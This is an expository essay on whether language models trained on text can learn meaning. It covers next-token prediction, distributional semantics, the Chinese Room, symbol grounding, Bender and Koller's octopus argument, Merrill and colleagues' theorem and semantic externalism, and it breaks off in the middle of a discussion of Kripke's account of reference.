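# Meaning, Imagination and Values in Language Models, and the Limits of Statistical Pattern Recognition

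## What a language model learns from text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions, write code and discuss ethics, but people disagree sharply about how much they understand, if anything. Sceptics hold that a system trained this way learns only the form of language, the marks and the patterns in which they occur, and not what the words mean. On similar grounds, they doubt that it can imagine anything or grasp what people value. Defenders reply that human writing contains a great deal of information about the world and about people, and that a system must learn some of it to predict the writing well. The two sides mostly agree on how the training works.

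### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The fragments don't have to be meaningful. Millière and Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics".

Developers collect an enormous body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. At each position in it the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". The text itself supplies the right answer, which is why course slides from Vassar College (2025) describe the procedure as self-supervised. The penalty for a passage, known as the loss, is a sum over its tokens:

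$$L = -\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

A token that the model had given probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. With natural logarithms, a token at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or the state of the world. The model is a neural network, made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's first guesses are no better than chance. Gradient descent then repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training a model this way is called next-token prediction.

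Bare counting already does a crude version of the job. Take a corpus of four sentences:

- The cat saw the vet.
- The dog saw the vet.
- The cat ate the fish.
- The dog ate the bone.

"The" occurs eight times, and "cat" follows it twice, so the estimated probability of "cat" after "the" is 2/8, or 0.25. "Dog" and "vet" have the same probability, while "fish" and "bone" have 1/8 each. "Saw" and "ate" each follow "cat" once, so each has probability 0.5. "The" always follows either verb, so its probability there is 1. Given the opening "the", "The cat saw the vet" has probability 0.25 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.25, which is 1/32, and a loss of 3.47.

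"The cat ate the bone" is not in the corpus, but it gets a probability of 1/64 and a loss of 4.16 because each pair of adjacent words in it is. "The vet saw the cat" is equally good English but gets a probability of zero, because nothing in the corpus follows "vet". Using more of the preceding words makes some predictions more certain. The probability of "vet" rises from 0.25 after "the" to 1 after "saw the", because "vet" is the only word that follows "saw the" in the corpus. But most long strings of words never occur in any corpus, so there are no counts from which to predict the next word. A better predictor needs some way to treat different words as similar.

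### Words that keep the same company

The same four sentences contain the means to do that. For each noun, count a few of the contexts in which it turns up:

| Noun | before "saw" | before "ate" | after "saw the" | after "ate the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| vet | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| fish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that we can treat as a point in space. "Cat" and "dog" are at the same point, "fish" and "bone" are at another, and "vet" has its own. The counts separate the pets from their food, although nobody supplied any information about either. A modern model learns its vectors in training, along with its other parameters, instead of keeping such counts. Its vectors are much longer, but the effect is similar. *Distributional Semantics* (Boleda, 2026) shows a map of 569 English nouns on which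 "mayonnaise", "ketchup" and "mustard" are closer to one another than to "jam" or "syrup".

The underlying idea is the distributional hypothesis, that words similar in meaning occur in similar contexts. In *Distributional Structure*, the American linguist Zellig Harris (1954) wrote that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their surroundings tend to differ. He observed that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, apart from ones like "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". "Lawyer" shares some of those surroundings but rarely occurs in sentences about eye examinations. Harris did not equate distribution with meaning, and he denied that the structure of a language matches any independent structure of meanings one to one.

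"You shall know a word by the company it keeps" comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth's *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory* (1957). His example was "ass", which keeps company with "you silly" and "don't be such an". Textbooks usually cite Firth together with Zellig Harris, but *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) finds that their theories are quite different. Harris studied only relations among linguistic forms. For Firth, the surrounding words gave only part of a word's meaning, and the context of an utterance also included the people present, what they were doing and the objects around them. A text corpus contains the relations Harris studied, but only written traces of the wider context Firth described. Firth's theory therefore doesn't support the claim that text alone is enough to learn meaning.

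If each word has one fixed vector, "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the computer device. The transformer, the design behind most current models, handles this problem with attention. At each layer, attention updates a token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens in the passage, weighted by their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can take in a lot of information from "class". After many layers, the vectors reflect whole passages, and the model predicts the next token from them.

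### What happens after prediction

Training only on next-token prediction produces a base model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe this as a completion engine that continues text plausibly but is unreliable at following instructions. Given an exam question, it may well write more exam questions instead of an answer.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it further on chosen examples of requests with good responses. Next, people rank several responses to the same request, a separate model learns from these rankings to score responses, and developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Many recent models are also trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training on the chosen examples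 is still next-token prediction, but training with rankings or checkable problems rewards the response as a whole rather than the prediction of each token.

It is hard to tell how much ability post-training adds and how much it only brings out. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, reports that two base models could do almost none of the analysis, and that post-training seemed to add particular skills that did not carry over to others. But the base models may have failed partly because of the test's format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a base model that cannot answer in the form a test requires may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions.

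Either way, "only a next-word predictor" describes how a base model came about and leaves out much of what a finished model does. Millière and Buckner call the step from the one to the other the redescription fallacy, and they find two mistakes in it. It ignores post-training, and it takes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of the system. Their 2024 survey has a good comparison: a piano is a set of hammers striking strings, and it produces harmony all the same. (A brain is a set of cells firing.)

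Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) that post-training gives language models a new function. They compare the models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40, in their view, is still a water displacer even though people use it as a lubricant, because the company never reworked the formula for that purpose. Language models are more like Play-Doh because developers rework them to answer questions and give advice. They also ask why a model trained on baseball can name pitchers from the 1970s but cannot explain how to whisk an egg. A model trained on baking also predicts tokens, so token prediction cannot explain the difference between the two.

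This does not show that a model understands the questions it answers, an issue Grzankowski and colleagues set aside. It also does not make the training objective irrelevant. The fallacy is to infer a limitation from the objective without showing why a system trained that way could not have the ability in question. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) attempts to show this for planning, and traces certain failures to the objective itself rather than to the transformer.

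### Near the training data and far from it

Language models reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they also produce text found nowhere in it and can memorise only a limited amount. The table of counts above also produced one new sentence. This is evidence against the simplest sceptical account, that models store their training text and play it back. That account resembles a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, now nicknamed Blockhead, which converses by looking up every reply in a giant list.

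Sceptics can accept all that and make the stronger argument that models interpolate. Interpolation means handling cases similar enough to the training examples for those examples to guide the answer, while extrapolation means handling cases where the training data offer little or no guidance. In the toy corpus, "The cat ate the bone" is interpolation, and "The vet saw the cat" would have been extrapolation. These sceptics claim that language models interpolate very well, on a scale that makes it look like extrapolation, but fail when a task really is unfamiliar.

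The evidence for this is brittleness, meaning that small changes to a familiar problem ruin performance. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) recount a dispute over puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE; what does MNO become?" In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person at them. Lewis and Mitchell then found that scores dropped when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked any general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group answered that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which those models did badly without a tool, so the drop might reflect poor counting. These models are now old, but similar disputes recur over newer ones.

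There is also evidence that language models extrapolate. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner report, researchers trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were adjacent. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated them. The researchers controlled the corpus, so they knew the test lay outside it. Nobody can be as sure about a model trained on much of the internet, and the two sides have not agreed on how to measure closeness to the training data. Without an agreed measure, a sceptic can call any success "interpolation". Brittleness is also weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks, because people are brittle too. They accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable, and we do not conclude that they cannot reason.

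### Performance and competence

Disputes of this kind rest on the distinction between performance and competence, which Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on some task, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other. For example, a student may do well by cheating, or know the material but panic and fail.

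A language model can score well on a test without having the ability being tested if the questions, or close relatives of them, were in its training data, or if a superficial cue happens to go with the right answers. It can also score badly despite having the ability. Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model tracks grammar. They either asked it which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or checked which one it gave the higher probability. Models often did better with the second method, and Hu and Frank's explanation is that judging sentences is an extra task on top of grammar. In another case, people had done better than models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people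 or better.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that an extra demand can excuse a model's failure only if it actually lowers performance and is separate from the ability being tested. This rules out the easiest excuses. For example, poor counting can excuse a failure at analogy but not a failure at counting. Even with this condition, behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a model has an ability. This is one reason researchers also look inside models, for instance with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a given property off a model's internal activity.

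### Three claims to keep apart

When people argue about whether language models have abilities such as understanding, imagination or a grasp of right and wrong, they tend to conflate three claims.

One claim about abilities such as understanding meaning is that a system trained on text cannot have them, even in principle. This is a claim about the training data, the objective and the architecture, so a good argument could establish it before anyone built a model, but poor test results could not establish it. The best-known attempt is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus argument, about a creature that knows language only from intercepted messages. Even if such an argument succeeds, it needs a further step to apply to current models, since many of them also train on images and nearly all go through post-training.

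Another claim is that present models lack the ability. Only evidence from trained models can support this claim, and that evidence goes out of date. Cohn-Gordon recalls in *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind* that GPT-3, when asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, answered toast and fruit. Critics took this as proof that the system understood nothing. Asked the same question, its successor, ChatGPT, replied that fried eggs are not alive and do not eat. One better answer does not demonstrate understanding, but the old answer is no longer evidence about current systems.

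The remaining claim is that present tests cannot establish whether a model has a given ability. On this view, right answers might come from the ability, from memory or from a shortcut, and wrong answers might come from the format of the test. Nothing we can yet measure would separate these explanations. Anyone who takes this position about a test cannot consistently cite the same test as proof that the ability is missing.

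## The argument that form alone cannot give meaning

Two well-known thought experiments preceded Bender and Koller's octopus, and both involve someone who doesn't know Chinese. The three arguments are easy to confuse, but their proponents disagree about what a machine would need to understand language.

### The room and the dictionary

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger. Some researchers said the program literally understood the story.

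In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) replied by imagining himself in a locked room. He has batches of Chinese writing, which look like squiggles to him, and a rulebook in English for deciding which squiggles to hand out in response to which others. To the people outside, the squiggles are questions and answers, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

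Defenders of the programs answered that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and then the system would contain nothing that isn't in him. One can still say that the memorised program is a second system in the same head. Searle thought this second system would know only that one squiggle follows another, but the two sides disagree about whether that is all it would know. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle thought this would change nothing, because the camera's signals would reach him as more squiggles. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, but he thought understanding comes from the causal powers of the brain, or of something equivalent, and that running a program doesn't supply them.

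The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, made the argument with a dictionary. Suppose you try to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition sends you to more words you don't know. If you already speak another language, you might eventually manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because you know a lot about the world and what people write about. Harnad thought you could not learn Chinese as a first language this way. The entries mean something to Chinese readers, but he called that meaning "parasitic" on what is in the readers' heads. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them. His proposed solution starts from the senses. A system first learns to pick out horses, say, from the shapes they cast on its retina, and attaches the name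 "horse" to whatever it picks out. It can then learn more words from definitions that use the names it already knows.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, stress how much these two arguments differ. Searle's covers every program, including neural networks, while Harnad's covered only systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped that neural networks would be part of the solution. Harnad's argument is also closer to the dispute over language models, because it is about what someone could learn from a dictionary alone. Searle's is not about learning, since his rulebook is already complete and works perfectly.

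### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), asked what a system could learn if it saw nothing but text. They count speech as form as well as writing, and they take meaning to be a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. Each pair (*e*, *i*) in *M* matches an expression with an intent it can convey, and to understand *e* is to work out *i*. The intent behind "Open the window!" involves an actual window. There is also a relation *C* between expressions and their standing meanings, which are what stays constant across all their uses. Listeners combine the standing meaning with what they know about the situation. For example, if a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", they have to work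 out that it means a hand inside the coat.

In the thought experiment, A and B, two English speakers stranded on separate islands, type messages to each other over an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see either island, but is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

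O manages small talk, because it only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it repeats something B often said in similar exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O doesn't understand the request and cannot help. Bender and Koller gave the same request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

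Bender and Koller add two simpler cases. In the first, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without being shown what any program does, and is then asked to run a program. In the second, a model is trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photos, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that both tests are ridiculous, and argue that this is because the training data lack what the task requires.

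They conclude that a system trained only on form has no way, even in principle, to learn meaning. More text would not help. The argument rests on three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely the intents that people use them to convey.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. A learner that has only form cannot learn how form relates to anything else.

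### Is meaning a relation to communicative intents?

Premise 1 conflates two kinds of meaning that philosophers of language usually separate. Millière and Buckner distinguish linguistic meaning, which an expression has in every context, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate on a particular occasion. Bender and Koller know the distinction and claim that a language model can learn neither kind, but the case for each is different. Knowing what a particular photographer wants may well require knowing about the photographer, whereas knowing that an oculist is an eye-doctor doesn't obviously require knowledge of anyone's intentions.

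The argument about standing meaning therefore depends on a further assumption, that a standing meaning must have an interpretation, such as a way to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world. This rules out from the start any theory on which an expression's meaning consists in its relations to other expressions or to a system's other internal states, including the kind Piantadosi and Hill defend for language models. Bender and Koller call their definition a working one and say they made it as general as they could. They also have a good reason for it, since people use language to tell each other about the world, and a theory of meaning that leaves this out is missing a lot. Still, someone who rejects the definition can accept everything else in the paper and deny its conclusion.

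Bender and Koller also allow that intents can be about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and file systems. Text is much closer to these subjects than it is to coconuts. The number seven, for example, has no sensation that an octopus would miss if it had read enough arithmetic. In an appendix, Bender and Koller wrongly suggested that no pure language model could do simple arithmetic. In *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an analysis of the debate, Julian Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 the sums from the appendix within months and got correct answers.

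### Is training text pure form?

Premise 2 is trivially true in one sense, since a text file contains only characters. But people arranged those characters, mostly knowing what they were talking about. Encyclopedias consist largely of true assertions. Recipes list steps, and the comments underneath report how the cake turned out. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* suggests that language models perform so well without sharing our situation because the patterns in human writing are tied to the contexts in which people made sense of it.

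The clearest case is computer code. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a function gives the expected output for a given input. When people pointed out that GitHub is full of these, Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from them. But they said that the learner's developer would have to equip it to recognise and interpret unit tests, and that it would then have partial grounding in addition to form.

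Michael answers that no special equipment is needed. If the text so far is an assertion that *f*(*x*) equals something, predicting the next token usually means working out *f*(*x*), so a model that gets better at prediction has to get better at this too. There are also less obvious clues. Programs almost always look up items in a list using whole numbers within the list's length, and a careful reader can learn something about how arithmetic works from this.

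Bender and Koller could count assertions in text as grounding, but then premise 2 is false of the text that developers actually use. If they count assertions as form instead, then form contains evidence about what expressions stand for, which casts doubt on premise 3.

The evidence is patchy, though. People report what is surprising and leave out what is obvious, so "black sheep" is a common phrase and "pigs fly" may well be more common than "pigs walk". There are also no unit tests for words like "coconut". Michael also notes that programmers' habits in choosing what to test could systematically mislead a learner, who would not necessarily discover the error through passive reading, however extensive.

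Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained only to predict strings. They explicitly exclude training on data that mark relations of meaning, such as pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other. Most current models therefore fall outside the argument as stated, although this doesn't establish how much meaning post-training and images provide.

### Some of the meaning or none of it

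Statisticians routinely infer things that are not in their data, so premise 3 is less obvious than it sounds. Bender later told TIME that anyone who thinks a system can learn what its training data lack is "expecting magic", but Michael gives the example of the hidden Markov model, a standard method that takes a sequence of observations and infers the unobserved states that produced them. It can't infer what the states are called. For example, it may infer that there are two kinds of day, and that people carry umbrellas on one of them, but not that we call those days rainy. The method works only because it assumes a particular structure in advance, and nobody knows whether language models have suitable assumptions built in.

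He also imagines the octopus learning about colour. From the messages, O has worked out where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, from warm to cool and from vivid to washed out, but it doesn't know what the scales measure. O then swims to A's island, where A shows it something light, something dark, something warm and so on. O can now pick out lavender things, although nobody has shown it any. Michael says O learned what "lavender" means partly underwater and partly on land, which seems right. Bender granted something close to this at the conference where the paper appeared. She said that a learner given a toehold could in principle use the structure of language to get a long way.

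So even if a text-only learner cannot learn all of meaning, it may still learn some of it. Bender and Koller conclude that language models do not learn meaning, but they also say that BERT, another early model, has probably learned "something about meaning", which they describe as an incomplete reflection of it.

*Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) starts from Harnad's point that looking up words in dictionary definitions eventually leads in a circle, and asks how many words a person must know by other means to learn the rest from definitions. Harnad now puts the answer at as few as 1,000, a small part of an adult's vocabulary and mostly words that children learn early. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a text-only model to a person born blind, who learns from language what animals look like. Such a person agrees with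 sighted people about most features and differs mainly on colour. The comparison is too generous to text-only models, since blind people can touch a dog, and they learned their first words with the help of their other senses.

Bender and Koller's evidence from children is weaker than it looks. They cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and studies in which toddlers learned the name of an object only from someone who was attending to it with them. But television shows things as well as naming them, so the Dutch children had more than form to learn from. They lacked interaction. Children also hear relatively little language. By Xie and Alanwar's figures, a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, which is three to five orders of magnitude less than the training text of a large language model. Children's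 failures are therefore weak evidence about what can be learned from far more text.

Branwen got some reasonable advice about the bear from GPT-3, but only after reworking the prompt, and the model may have been reproducing official guidance on wildlife. Michael warns against concluding much from this either way. He takes the octopus story to illustrate what is missing from O's input. The argument predicts O's failure, and the story is not evidence for the argument.

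### Merrill and colleagues' theorem

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, formalize the dispute about unit tests mathematically. They accept that a text-only system can't connect words to objects directly, but ask whether it could at least *emulate* understanding by building representations that preserve relations among meanings, in particular having the same value.

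Their learner can consult an "assertion oracle". It names two expressions, *e* and *e′*, and a context κ, which is the text before and after them. The oracle replies

$$\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \text{ and } e' \text{ have the same value in } \kappa \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This gives the learner far more help than any real corpus, because the oracle answers every question and never makes a mistake. After finitely many questions, the learner must give each expression a representation. A separate procedure, with no access to the oracle, then compares two representations and decides whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. Emulation succeeds only if this procedure is correct for every pair of expressions in every context where both are valid.

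This is possible for languages that are *strongly transparent*, meaning that an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. For example, suppose a language of sums has only the symbols +, 1, 2 and 3. The learner lists every possible string of these symbols, shortest first, with strings of the same length sorted in that symbol order. The first four strings are therefore "+", "1", "2" and "3", at positions 1 to 4. To represent a sum, the learner goes down the list, asks the oracle whether each string has the same value as the sum, and writes down the position of the first one that does.

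| Expression | First string with the same value | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1+2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2+1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2+2 | 1+3 | 40 |
| 3+1 | 1+3 | 40 |

The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself. Two sums get the same representation exactly when they are equal, so the learner can determine that 2+2 equals 3+1 even though the language has no numeral for four. But a representation such as 40 is only a label and doesn't link any expression to a number, so this is not yet meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

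Most programming languages are not strongly transparent, because a variable such as *x* can have different values in different places. To show that this can make emulation impossible, Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages based on Python. Each language has its own fixed number *M*, which may be infinite and which the learner doesn't know. Each program specifies a number *n* and defines a function, leq(), that returns True if *n* is less than *M* and False otherwise. The learner has to represent "leq()" and "True" so that comparing the two representations gives the correct result for every *n*.

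Suppose that *M* is infinite and the learner asks about *n* = 3, 10 and 50. Each time, the oracle answers that the two expressions have the same value. The learner has to stop asking at some point, so suppose it stops there. If *M* had been 51, the learner would have received the same three answers and built the same representations. But when *n* is 51, leq() is True if *M* is infinite and False if *M* is 51. Because the representations are identical, the verdict based on them is the same in both cases, and so is wrong in one. If the learner asks more questions, the same argument applies with a larger finite *M*.

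The proof is correct, but it depends heavily on the infinite case. If the learner knew that *M* was finite, it could find *M* by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until the oracle answered no. If *n* could never exceed 1,000, about ten well-chosen questions would suffice. More importantly, a learner that could run these programs and see what they print would fail in the same way unless it could also look up *M*, because the programs print True or False and the oracle already reveals which. Yet Bender and Koller said that outputs were what their Java example lacked. The theorem is therefore as much about the limits of finite evidence as about the limits of text.

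Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages. They expect the negative result to carry over, because English is harder than Python in some ways. For example, what "that" refers to can depend on what the speaker is pointing at, and their model includes nothing outside the text. But their standard, which allows no errors across infinitely many contexts, is much stricter than any we apply to people, and nobody understands English that well. The positive result doesn't carry over directly either, because no body of text contains the answer to every question.

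### Parrots and cheats

The best-known slogan in this debate, "stochastic parrot", comes from a paper that is mostly about other things. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models could be too big, and recommended weighing environmental and financial costs first and documenting training data carefully. It also described a language model as a stochastic (random) parrot, a system that haphazardly stitches together bits of language from its training data without any reference to meaning. Bender's page of press links, titled *Stochastic Parrots*, begins with stories from December 2020 about Timnit Gebru's forced exit from Google, which involved the paper. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender writes that the phrase eventually spread beyond the paper as people began to use it for language models in general.

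The "stochastic parrot" slogan adds no new argument. "Without any reference to meaning" restates the conclusion of the octopus paper, and "stitching together" poorly describes systems that generalise to sentences unlike those in their training text. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does make one separate point, that models generate text without communicative intent. This could be true even of a model that understood other people's intents well, because understanding a message and having something to say are different abilities.

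Harnad restated his position in December 2025, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, and extended it from rule-based programs to language models. He says that language models cheat, because they have no grounding themselves but exploit an enormous amount of text from people whose words are grounded. In his view, grounding requires learning categories by trial and error, and doing the right thing with the right kind of object. A camera is not enough, because the system also has to act. Once a learner has grounded about 1,000 words this way, it can learn the rest from definitions, and a language model could even teach it. The model itself has no grounded words, so Harnad thinks definitions cannot help it.

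This is the strict "none" answer, and it conflicts with Michael's colour example. Harnad holds that definitions ground a word only for someone who has already grounded the words in those definitions. Michael holds that the order shouldn't matter to a sufficiently clever learner, since O used the same knowledge about "lavender" on land that it had underwater. Michael seems right about how much the learner knows, but whether to call that knowledge "meaning" before the toehold arrives is partly a choice of words.

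Harnad also grants that language models pass the text-only Turing test, in which a machine's conversation must be indistinguishable from a person's. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. If Harnad is right, either their prediction is false or post-training supplied what training on form lacked. A sceptic can still agree with Harnad that models don't mean anything, but then can't use the bear example to show it.

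### Does meaning require consciousness?

The Chinese Room is persuasive partly because we imagine being in it, looking at symbols we can't understand. This suggests that what's missing is conscious understanding, and that nothing can mean anything to a system that isn't conscious. If so, the dispute about training data is secondary. A robot with excellent vision would still understand nothing if it weren't conscious, whereas a conscious model might understand something even if it were trained only on text.

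There are reasons to doubt that understanding requires consciousness. People still know what "coconut" means during dreamless sleep, and we usually work out what "it" refers to in a sentence unconsciously. A defender can reply that these states count as understanding only because they belong to someone who can become conscious of them. That may be right, but it needs an argument that the Chinese room thought experiment doesn't provide.

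Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even consciousness would not be enough to give signs meaning. Someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them is conscious and acting on purpose, yet the signs mean nothing to them. He says the copier lacks commitment to a content that can be correct or incorrect for them. The example shows that consciousness doesn't guarantee understanding of any particular signs, but it leaves open whether consciousness is necessary. Krzanowski also says that current models lack this commitment, and his main reason is that they optimise probabilities. Here he infers a missing ability from a training objective, which Millière and Buckner warned against.

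### What researchers believed in 2022

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues concluded that scepticism about whether future models could understand language might be premature. They thought it far from obvious that such models ever could, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not.

Their field was just as undecided. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed natural language processing (NLP) researchers in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports the answers of 327 who had at least two recent papers in the field's main venues. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67% for models that also had access to images or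 other kinds of data.

The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of the disagreement may have been about the word. Opinion also varied by region, with 61% of respondents in the United States agreeing that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans were heavily overrepresented in the sample, so support in the field may have been below half. Only 36% of respondents thought that text-only tests could in principle measure how well a model understands language. So at least some respondents believed that a model could learn to understand language from text but that no text-only test could show that it had.

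## Whether a model's words refer to anything

Bender and Koller asked what a system could learn from text. Whether the system's words refer to anything is a separate question, and they could do so even if Bender and Koller's argument succeeds. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it is about, such as the relation between "Paris" and the city. A sentence containing "Paris" can be true or false of the city only if the word refers to it.

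In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) introduce the problem with two instances of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the first, ants crawling through the sand at a picnic happen to leave a trail that spells it. In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends it in a message. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved it. But what he wrote is false about Peano, an Italian mathematician, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano. The ants' trail isn't about anyone, so it is neither true nor false. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's output of the same sentence is more like the trail or the message.

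### Naming people we know almost nothing about

On one view, a name refers to a person because of what the speaker knows about them. You have read about Barack Obama and seen him on television, and your word "Obama" refers to him because this information fits only him. Philosophers usually credit versions of this view to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. If it is right, the names a language model uses seem unlikely to refer to anyone, since the model has never seen anyone and it is debatable whether it knows anything.

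The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued against the view in the 1970s. Suppose a man hears someone in the marketplace mention Richard Feynman. He gathers that Feynman is a famous physicist, but he can't distinguish Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist, and he has forgotten who mentioned the name. He still refers to Feynman when he says "Feynman". Kripke's explanation was that Feynman's parents fixed what the name refers to when they named their baby. They talked about him to their friends, and speakers passed on the name and its reference until it reached the man.

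Luke's case is even clearer. Suppose the false sentence was all he had ever heard about Peano. If Luke's word "Peano" referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true.

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they have said something false, so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam explained this partly by saying that ordinary speakers defer to experts, using "beech" for whatever people who know trees use it for.

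Kripke and Putnam are the best-known defenders of semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, which the speaker may not know. The view has critics but has dominated the philosophy of language since the 1980s.

### Inheriting reference from the training text

Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models. Their argument has four premises:

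1. A speaker can refer to someone without having met them, being able to identify them, or having any true beliefs of substance about them.
2. The speaker's word refers because the speaker belongs to a community whose use of the word traces back to its bearer.
3. The words in a model's training text come from communities of this kind.
4. A model trained on that text belongs to such a community, in whatever sense premise 2 requires.

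If all four are true, the model's word "Peano" refers to Peano.

Premise 3 changes what we should say about training on form, because the strings in a corpus have histories that fix what they refer to, even if nobody can recover those histories from the text. Luke's word refers to Peano even though he is wrong about where it came from. By the same reasoning, the octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the octopus couldn't recognise one. This would not refute Bender and Koller, who were asking what the octopus could learn. It does mean that reference is easy to achieve and shows very little about understanding.

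Premise 4 is the weak point, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved it. Their evidence for it is that chatbots talk with us in fairly ordinary ways. They also consider the objection that members of a community must draw the inferences other members draw, for instance from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". But a system trained on text is in a good position to learn such connections between words.

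They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example shows that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but it doesn't show that a language model can refer, because Izzy has a human mind and presumably means what he writes.

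### Kripke's aardvark

Kripke thought that someone who learns a name joins the chain of speakers who pass it on only if they intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and decide it would suit my pet aardvark, my word refers to the aardvark, even though I got the name from people talking about the emperor. If language models have no intentions, they can't meet Kripke's condition.

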